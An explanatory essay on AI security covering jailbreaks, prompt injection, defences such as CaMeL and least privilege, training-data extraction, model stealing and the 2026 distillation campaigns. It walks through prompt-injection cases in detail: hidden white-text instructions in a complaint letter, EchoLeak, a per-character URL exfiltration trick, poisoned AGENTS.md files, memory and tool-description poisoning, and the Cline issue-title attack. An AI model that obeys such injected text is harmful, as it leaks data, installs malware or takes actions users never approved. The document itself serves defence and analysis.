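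Limiting how much an attacker may change a photograph is a rough way to ensure that it still shows the same thing. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. The developer wants the model to refuse a dangerous request however the user words it, so a completely rewritten prompt is as valid an attack as one with a single changed letter. Numerical distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase may preserve the meaning with hardly any of the same words.

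Without a limit on how an attacker can change the input, nobody can list the changes that a defence must withstand. Developers can train a model on known jailbreaks, but they don't know whether it will resist others. Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder, because "harmful" has no exact definition. Researchers often use another language model to label the answers, and some of these models label any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

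Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may bring little progress, given that the image version of the problem, which has clear rules, is still largely unsolved. This may be too pessimistic about practice, since developers can make jailbreaks more laborious even if they can't rule them out. The warning is fair about measurement, though, because when a new model resists the known jailbreaks, it may be safer, or people may not have found the right prompt yet.

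### Why not submit something else?

The same objection applies to images if the attacker can choose the picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

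Researchers tested a defended digit classifier that nobody had broken with changes within the size limit it was designed to withstand. Drawing a straight line across a digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model. People could still read the digits, but the changes were far larger than the limit.

The simplest alternative is to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this easier. In the table above, the best undefended CIFAR-10 model gets 0.5% of ordinary images wrong, so an attacker needs about 200 tries on average. The most robust model gets 6.4% wrong, so the attacker needs about 16.

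Ian Goodfellow, who helped start this line of research, co-wrote the 2018 paper but disagreed with part of it and said so in the text. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A rare mistake on an odd photograph may be useless to an attacker who needs a particular result, whereas a gradient attack produces mistakes on demand. He therefore wanted developers to weigh both kinds of accuracy by how often they expect to be attacked.

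The table allows a rough version of that calculation for CIFAR-10. Let a be the share of inputs that are small-change attacks, and assume that the undefended model fails on all of them. The two models are equally accurate when

(1 − a) × 93.6 + a × 75.28 = (1 − a) × 99.5

which gives a ≈ 7.3%. Few systems are likely to face that many attacks of this kind. But if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the defended model is worth having once attacks exceed about 0.8% of inputs.

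Researchers also study small input changes for reasons unrelated to attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats them as a measure of how differently people and machines make decisions, since a model that beats people on ordinary images may do no better than guessing on altered ones. This is a good reason for research, but it doesn't help a bank decide what to buy.

For security, Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument wherever attackers can choose their own inputs. Training the loan model to resist changes of 0.06 would not stop an applicant from leaving out half his debts. Such training might have a narrow use in a model that reads cheques, where a forger could alter a few dots so that the machine reads $900 as $9,000 while a person still sees $900. An invisible change helps the forger only if someone glances at the cheque without checking the amount. If a teller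 compares the image with the payment, the bank will reverse it, and if nobody looks at the cheque, the forger has no need to keep the change small.

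## What if the model reads untrusted text and can act on it?

A forger can alter a cheque to make a machine misread the amount. An attacker can also put instructions in a letter that a language model reads, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, it can happen without the user ever seeing the attacker's text.

Suppose the bank's complaints assistant receives a customer's letter along with the bank's instructions to summarize it and draft a reply. The application joins the instructions and the letter into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers usually put special markers around each part and train the model to give the bank's part priority. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the software stops the model from following instructions in the letter. The priority is only a learned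 tendency, which a well-worded letter may overcome.

Web programmers had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which applications query databases. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL into a surname field, the database may run the fragment and reveal or erase other people's records. The main remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the text cannot change the command.

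A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers may therefore never fully fix prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually correct such a program, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. He seems right about the model itself, though engineers can build some of the missing separation into the system around it.

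### From a letter to a booked room

Suppose a customer emails a bank to complain about a late card and adds a request, in white type on a white background, for a meeting room on Friday under the name "Cake". The bank's assistant can use the calendar because it sometimes schedules calls with customers. The hidden request crosses four trust boundaries.

1. **Customer to inbox.** Anyone may write to the bank, so the letter arrives untrusted. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
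2. **Inbox to prompt.** The application puts the letter in the same sequence as the bank's instructions. An employee would see only the complaint, but the model also receives the white text.
3. **Model to calendar.** The model follows the sentence and outputs a booking request. The application forwards it with the bank's own credentials, so it looks like any other request from a trusted program.
4. **Calendar to staff.** The calendar books the room and sends out invitations, and employees assume that a colleague arranged the meeting.

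The damage is limited to an empty room and some disappointed employees. If the assistant had a payments tool instead of a calendar, the same four steps could lead it to pay out a refund. The bank could have stopped the booking at the third boundary, without improving the model, by refusing calendar requests unless the customer had asked for a call through the bank's own form.

### Private data and a way out

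If the assistant can only read the letter and show an employee a draft, an attacker's letter can at worst spoil the draft. If it can also look up any customer's record, the letter might get somebody else's balance into the draft, where the employee may notice it. If it can also send the reply itself, the balance goes to the attacker. The assistant then has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025) had already seen such thefts demonstrated in a dozen products.

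Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but it is easy to overlook a way for data to leave the system. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that began with a meeting invitation containing instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about the day's meetings, it wrote a summary of private ones into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many companies. Google has since fixed the flaw.

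OpenAI tried to block one way of stealing data from ChatGPT by stopping it from adding anything to a web address it opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that researchers at the security firm Radware got round this by supplying a set of finished addresses, one for each character, so that the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the stolen text. OpenAI fixed that in December 2025. In February 2026 it blocked another method, which used the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

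The trifecta rule covers only data theft. An assistant that reads letters and can pay refunds may lose the bank money even if it can't access private records.

### Documents, memories and tool descriptions

Many assistants use retrieval, which means they search a collection for passages relevant to a question and paste them into the prompt. An attacker only has to get a document into the collection, and the user may never open that document.

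Coding agents also look for files of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md. The company Forever Security found one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions for the agent to install malware. A website can put a file in that folder without the user clicking anything. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers stopped this attack before it did serious damage, then reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They saw no bug for either company to patch, because both agents are supposed to follow such files.

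Stored memory makes an injection last longer. An assistant with memory saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompts of later ones. If a hostile email gets an instruction into those notes, deleting the email doesn't remove the instruction. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes how Radware demonstrated this against ChatGPT too. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that separate research teams published four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory. An engineer should ask who can write to the memory and whether each note records where it came from.

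An agent chooses among its tools by reading descriptions written by the tools' publishers, and a dishonest publisher can put instructions in a description. Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, which supply tools to agents through a common protocol, and "skills", which are packages of instructions for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. None of those skills ran malicious code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for such code would have missed them. Ox also found that 82% of the flagged MCP servers were malicious from the first version it observed, so pinning an old version would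 not have helped with those.

A prompt injection may come from a well-known supplier. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse.

### EchoLeak: one email to Copilot

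Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that one crafted email could make Copilot leak data it had retrieved, without the victim clicking anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack got past two defences that Microsoft already had, a classifier that looked for injected prompts and a filter that removed outside links (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their report on 11 June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers had nothing to install (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

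In June 2026, after the fix, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Copilot. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and files.

### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

In the next case, an attacker did reach the public. Cline is an open-source coding tool whose developers use the website GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues. The application pasted each issue's title into the prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine it worked on.

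The agent's permissions let it read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. However, its job shared a cache of saved files with the job that published nightly releases. An attacker who got the agent to run a command could plant files in the cache, and the release job would load them while it held Cline's publishing credentials. An engineer who checked only the agent's permissions would have missed this route.

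The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to the company's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

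On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for, and was otherwise identical to the previous version. The release stayed available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no theft of user data.

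The evidence is less certain than that headline suggests. In *Clinejection*, Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) saw signs that someone had poisoned the cache. He thought the issue agent was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records only that an unknown actor "reportedly" used prompt injection.

Cline has since removed the cache from its release jobs and replaced the long-lived npm token with credentials tied to a particular release run. Rizwan writes that giving such an agent a command line was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

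### Four kinds of defence

Engineers can train the model to ignore injected instructions, filter what it reads, have a person approve what it does, or limit what untrusted text can influence. The table compares these defences. The training and filter figures come from Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the CaMeL figures from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), and the figures for Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tools, from *INFUSE* (2026). The tests used different models and attacks, so the rows don't form a ranking.

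| Defence | How often attacks succeeded | Effect on the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Training (PIPETTE) | Under 0.5% of attempts with ready-made attacks; up to 10% of 40 hard cases with persistent attackers | 64.95% completed with no attack, 61.86% before the training |
| Detection filter (PromptGuard) | Slightly less often than with PIPETTE, under one attack | 16.19% completed under that attack |
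| Human approval | Not measured | Not measured |
| Separated design (CaMeL) | 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, 0.0% in a version for several agents, 12.9% with neither | Modest loss for the strongest models in the version for several agents |
| Restricted tools (Progent) | No measurable reduction | 64–75% lower on three of four models |

To train a model against injection, developers run automated attacks on it, keep those that work and reward the model for resisting them. Training on more attacks doesn't always help. In the PIPETTE study, one tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set was easier to hijack. At worst, it was hijacked in 19 of 40 hard tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger set produced the weaker defence in three of the study's four set-ups. The researchers suspect that the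 tools kept rewording a few tricks, so PIPETTE rewards the attacking program for finding new techniques. It also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request.

A filter such as PromptGuard discards any document that looks like an attack, along with the information the agent needed from it. This explains the low rate of finished tasks. At the bank, the filter might discard a customer's complaint because it quotes a scammer's message. Filters that search for known phrases are also easy to evade, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

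The benchmarks behind these figures run with no person approving actions, so they don't measure how well approval works. That probably depends on what the person sees and how often. An employee who has to confirm 300 routine steps a day will soon stop reading them, but one who confirms only refunds and emails to new addresses, and sees the exact amount or recipient each time, has a fair chance of noticing a bad one.

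### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps the model that makes the plan away from untrusted text. If an employee asks the assistant to email the standard apology to the address given in a complaint, that model plans the task without reading the complaint.

1. A "privileged" model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, find the address, send the apology.
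2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the address without showing it to the privileged model, and labels it with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels and values against the bank's policy, which might allow only the address on the customer's file.

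The hidden sentence about cake can't book a room, because the program contains no booking step and the quarantined model has no access to a calendar. This design is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, since the plan is complete before the untrusted text arrives. The letter can still supply a false address, which is why the policy check matters. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without such policies, so their figures measure only the effect of the separation.

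The separation can fail when agents pass work to each other. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, three agents were all using CaMeL. A coordinating agent received the full details of job applicants from a database agent, had them summarised, and pasted the summary into a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request, including a planted line, as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' multi-agent version of CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

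*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any step runs. A bank could use it to enforce a rule such as "no refund until an employee has approved it". Before reading any letters, the bank could reject a plan that lacks the approval step. The check handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes blocks safe plans.

Planning first works well for tasks whose steps are known in advance. It works much less well for a task like "deal with whatever this customer asks for", because the right steps depend on the customer's letter. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on open-ended tasks like this, some of which include helpful instructions that the agent finds as it works. Nearly all the defences that had been almost perfect on older benchmarks performed poorly on these tasks.

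*INFUSE* also found no measurable gain from a "CaMeL-style" control. The researchers adapted only CaMeL's policy idea, using it as a gate in front of an agent's command line, and they limit their conclusion to that adaptation. The result suggests that a partial copy may not provide CaMeL's security, but it is weak evidence against CaMeL itself.

### Can engineers rely on the model?

The case for relying on better models has strengthened. PIPETTE blocked almost all ready-made attacks while its agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks, so resisting attacks need not make an agent less useful. In the *INFUSE* experiments, a specially trained model was the only added defence that measurably improved security. Training also covers open-ended tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, and it doesn't require a separate policy for each tool.

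However, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, someone who sends 200 different letters has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Attackers can also revise their text as they go. In the PIPETTE study, those who did so for about 250 tries hijacked the agent in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that models become more susceptible to injected instructions as they get better at following instructions. PIPETTE's results suggest that training can offset this, at least in small models, but nobody has shown that it removes the risk.

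A 0.5% failure rate is acceptable if a failure produces a bad draft that an employee will read, but not if it sends a customer's record to a stranger. Engineers should therefore set permissions as though the attacker controlled the model. Training still helps because it reduces how often the system has to rely on those limits.

### Separate permissions for the user, the model and each tool

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. Many assistants simply inherit everything their user may do. David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An action is then allowed only if it passes three tests:

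allowed = the user may do it, and the task needs it, and the writer of the text may do it

A bank employee may open thousands of customers' records, but the writer of a complaint may see only his own. While the model handles his letter, it should be able to reach only that record. The permissions might look like this:

| Person or part | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Open the records of customers she serves; approve refunds up to $200 | Approve larger refunds |
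| Model, while handling a letter | Read the letter and its writer's record; propose a reply or refund | Send, pay or change anything |
| Record lookup | Return the record for the customer number attached to the case | Accept a customer number from the model |
| Email tool | Send an approved reply to the address on file | Use an address from the letter |
| Refund tool | Pay an approved amount into the customer's own account | Pay any other account |

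The application has to take the customer number from the bank's own case file. If the model could choose the number, an attacker could send a letter telling it to use a different one. Each tool should also have its own credentials, so that an attacker who takes over the email tool can't pay refunds. These limits also help if an agent oversteps its task without an attacker's influence.

Engineers also need to trace what each part of the system can reach indirectly, as the cache at Cline showed. Khan advised the company to remove the agent's access to the command line and to publish nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that could not publish the main product. Cloud services can also add hidden permissions. In January 2026, researchers at XM Cyber reported that someone with minimal access to Google's Vertex AI could take over the more powerful accounts that run agents there.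 Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

Strict permissions make some work slower. If a complaint includes letters from two customers in a dispute, the model should use only the records that both are entitled to see, and an employee will have to look up the rest.

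## What can outsiders extract from the model?

Permissions control which records an agent can look up, but they don't protect information stored in the model's weights during training. Someone who can only send questions and read the answers may still learn about the training data or copy the model's behavior. Agents leaking private records through their tools is a separate problem. The table lists four things an outsider can take.

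| What the outsider gets | Example at the bank | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: whether a record was in the training data | Someone learns that a job applicant was once in debt collection | The record, and the model's answers or scores |
| Training text | The complaints assistant recites a customer's old letter | Answers, and often the start of the text |
| Behaviour | A rival builds a model that makes the same loan decisions | Many answers |
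| Weights | A rival runs the bank's own model | The file, or a few exact scores if the model is tiny |

### Was this record in the training data?

Suppose the bank trains a model to estimate customers' income from their other details, using only the records of customers in debt collection. An employer knows all these details about a job applicant and wants to find out whether he was one of those customers. This is called membership inference, and it tests the hypothesis that the bank trained on his record against the hypothesis that it didn't.

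The test uses the model's loss on the record, a number that is high when the model gives the true answer a low probability. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses. But some records are easy for any model, so a low loss alone proves little. The employer therefore trains many models on similar data, half of them with the applicant's record and half without. Say the loss averages 2.4 with the record and 3.0 without it, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The bank's model has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.5 standard deviations from the first average and 2.5 from the second:

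likelihood ratio = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

The result is about 20 times as likely if the bank used the record as if it did not. An employer who thought the chances were even that the applicant had been in collection should now be 95% sure. If only one such applicant in a hundred had been in collection, the employer should be about 17% sure.

Most candidates are usually not members, so an attack's false-positive rate matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the training data. One attack identifies 60% of members but wrongly flags 40% of the others, so it flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members. A second attack identifies only 5% of members but wrongly flags just 0.01% of the others, so it flags 50 members and about 10 non-members. The first has the higher accuracy averaged over members and non-members (60% against 52.5%), but 98.5% of its flags are wrong,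 while about five in six of the second's are right. For this reason, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

Researchers disagree about how well outsiders can tell whether a text was in a large language model's training data. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested several attacks that attempt this on models with up to 12 billion weights, and most did little better than guessing. Training typically uses each document only once or a few times among billions, so a single document has little effect on the model. Some earlier successes came from flawed tests, in which the texts from the training data were older than the texts from outside it. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that on such data, a method that looks for clues like dates, without using the model at all, could beat the published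 attacks.

Most of those attacks saved compute by skipping the reference models. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models of up to a billion weights and got better results. But in realistic settings, given a randomly chosen member and a randomly chosen non-member, their attack picked out the member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither result is reassuring for a bank that fine-tunes on a few thousand letters and goes through them several times, since each letter then has far more influence on the model.

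### Text that comes out word for word

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of certain books open models had memorised. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. For 42% of the passages in the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so. A 50% chance requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5), which guessing can't explain. The model had memorised much less of most other books.

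This method needs the model's probabilities, which hosted models usually hide. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (January 2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models. They asked each model to continue the opening of a book, using a jailbreak if it refused, and then kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that nearly matched the original. They recovered 76.8% of one Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the same book, and GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they show that hiding probabilities and training models to refuse did not prevent extraction.

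Text from a famous book is easy to extract because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. A model is much less likely to reproduce a letter that appears only once in its training data. Removing duplicates therefore helps. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. Before fine-tuning a model, a bank should check for repeated text and remove account numbers and names that the model doesn't need.

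### Differential privacy

Deduplication makes leaks rarer, while differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on them. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, set to zero in the rest of the calculation. The inequality limits the likelihood ratio in the employer's test to e^ε, whatever reference models he trains and whatever else he knows. If he starts from even odds, his belief that the record was used can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

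| ε | Highest belief from a 50% prior | Highest belief from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

With ε = 1 the employer remains in real doubt, but with ε = 8 the guarantee doesn't prevent the employer from becoming nearly certain, even about an unlikely candidate. Known attacks usually achieve much less than this limit, so training with ε = 8 may still protect people in practice, but the bank would be relying on tests rather than the proof.

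To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually calculate the gradient for each example separately, scale down any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, and add random noise to the sum before updating the weights. The limit keeps any single example from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make. The noise also keeps the model from learning some of what it should, especially from rare examples.

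Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much differentially private training can reduce a model's accuracy. Google trained the billion-weight model from scratch with ε = 2. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The gap was smaller on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where VaultGemma scored about 68% and Gemma 3 1B about 74%. The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

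The differential privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If ten sequences contain the same secret, the limit for all ten together is ε = 20, which guarantees almost nothing. The bank should ask a vendor who advertises differential privacy what counts as one record.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction still works if the bank's website shows only "approved" or "refused" instead of exact loan scores. The bank refuses applicants with no missed payments if their debts exceed 75% of income. A rival can find this limit by trying 50%, then 75%, and so on, halving the remaining range with each enquiry. After ten enquiries, the rival knows the limit to within about 0.1 percentage points. Ten more enquiries for applicants with one missed payment show a limit of 50%. The rival then knows that a missed payment counts as much as debts of 25% of income,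 which is enough to copy every decision. Hiding the scores raises the number of enquiries needed from two to about 20.

Large models have far too many weights to extract in full, but in 2024 Carlini and colleagues extracted part of some commercial ones, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which is much longer than the internal list. If the internal list had only two numbers, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two fixed lists. An attacker who collects enough score lists can therefore count the fixed lists and recover the last layer up to a change of coordinates.

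Customers could request the top few token scores and raise the scores of tokens they chose, which together let the researchers reconstruct the full score lists that the vendors' interfaces withheld. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, and they estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. The attack revealed only one of many layers, so it didn't produce a working copy of any model.

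### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A competitor can get a useful model without recovering the original's weights, by training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

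The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average, which assumes that "between May and July" means three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
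| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave a lower figure for Alibaba in an earlier letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare reports as 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. If both figures are right, Alibaba must have averaged over two million exchanges a day for the rest of June and July. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly three million a day, but Anthropic may also have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

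Most of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes before its final answer, because a model trained on Claude's output learns more from the steps than from the answer. Anthropic withholds the raw reasoning from customers and returns a reference that its own software can use to look the reasoning up later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations. Another lab tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

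Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, while its customers thought the answers came from its Kimi models. If the bank had rented Kimi, its customers' letters could have ended up with a company it had no contract with. The bank should ask any vendor whether requests ever leave the vendor's systems.

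### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, details that matched the public profiles of staff. It has not published enough of this evidence for outsiders to check. The US government has backed the accusations. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, signed a White House memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies.

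In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies by name, including StepFun, and call distillation the "critical core" of their development. They infer this from the scale of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it. The dates also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to be careful with the report's details.

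None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The replies have come from the Chinese government. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the memo's claims groundless. The commerce ministry called the September accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

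### When is training on outputs theft?

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026) that distillation is widely used and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on transcripts of Claude bought from resellers. Other critics point out that AI companies may have trained their own models on other people's work without paying for it, according to Newswav's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI*. It is hard for a company to object when others train on its model's answers if it defends its own training on published books.

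Anthropic tries to answer this objection by defining "illicit distillation" as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to reproduce a model's abilities without authorisation. The company says such campaigns typically rely on fraud, including stolen credit cards and access keys. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that most vendors of closed models also forbid distillation in their terms. O'Brien adds that American companies also build on Chinese models, citing a product that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had released that model openly for others to use.

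"Theft" covers two complaints here. Using stolen cards and keys is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. A company that pays under its own name and then trains on the answers has broken a contract, but calling that theft is much harder to justify, especially since US copyright generally protects only what people write. The accused companies may have done both, but a broad ban on training on outputs would also restrict honest researchers, which a law aimed at fraud would avoid.

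Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk because the student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It says that in its own research, a student gained dangerous abilities even from exchanges that contained little about dangerous subjects. This would be a serious problem even if nobody had broken a contract. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so independent tests of its safety claims would be valuable.

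### Stealing the file

A thief who copies the weight file gets the exact model without having to train it, and the vendor can't cut off his access or log his queries. He can fine-tune away the model's refusals, use its gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and use exact losses to test whether particular records were in the training data. Someone who distills the model, by training a student model on its outputs, gets only an imitation and has to pay for both the queries and the training.

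In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the open web about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. A 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building.

To guard against theft of the stored weights, the vendor has to keep few copies, encrypt them, restrict who can read them, and cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Limits on queries don't help against this kind of theft. The cap can slow theft without blocking normal use because answers are tiny compared with weights. At 10 megabits per second, a connection could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers every second, but a trillion weights at one byte each would take about nine days to leave.

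### What limits on access achieve

Rate limits are effective when each account belongs to a real person. If the bank checks identities and allows three loan enquiries a year, a rival who needs 20 has to recruit seven people. Rate limits are much less effective when an outsider can easily get many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts for nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds. A busy programming team could easily reach that rate.

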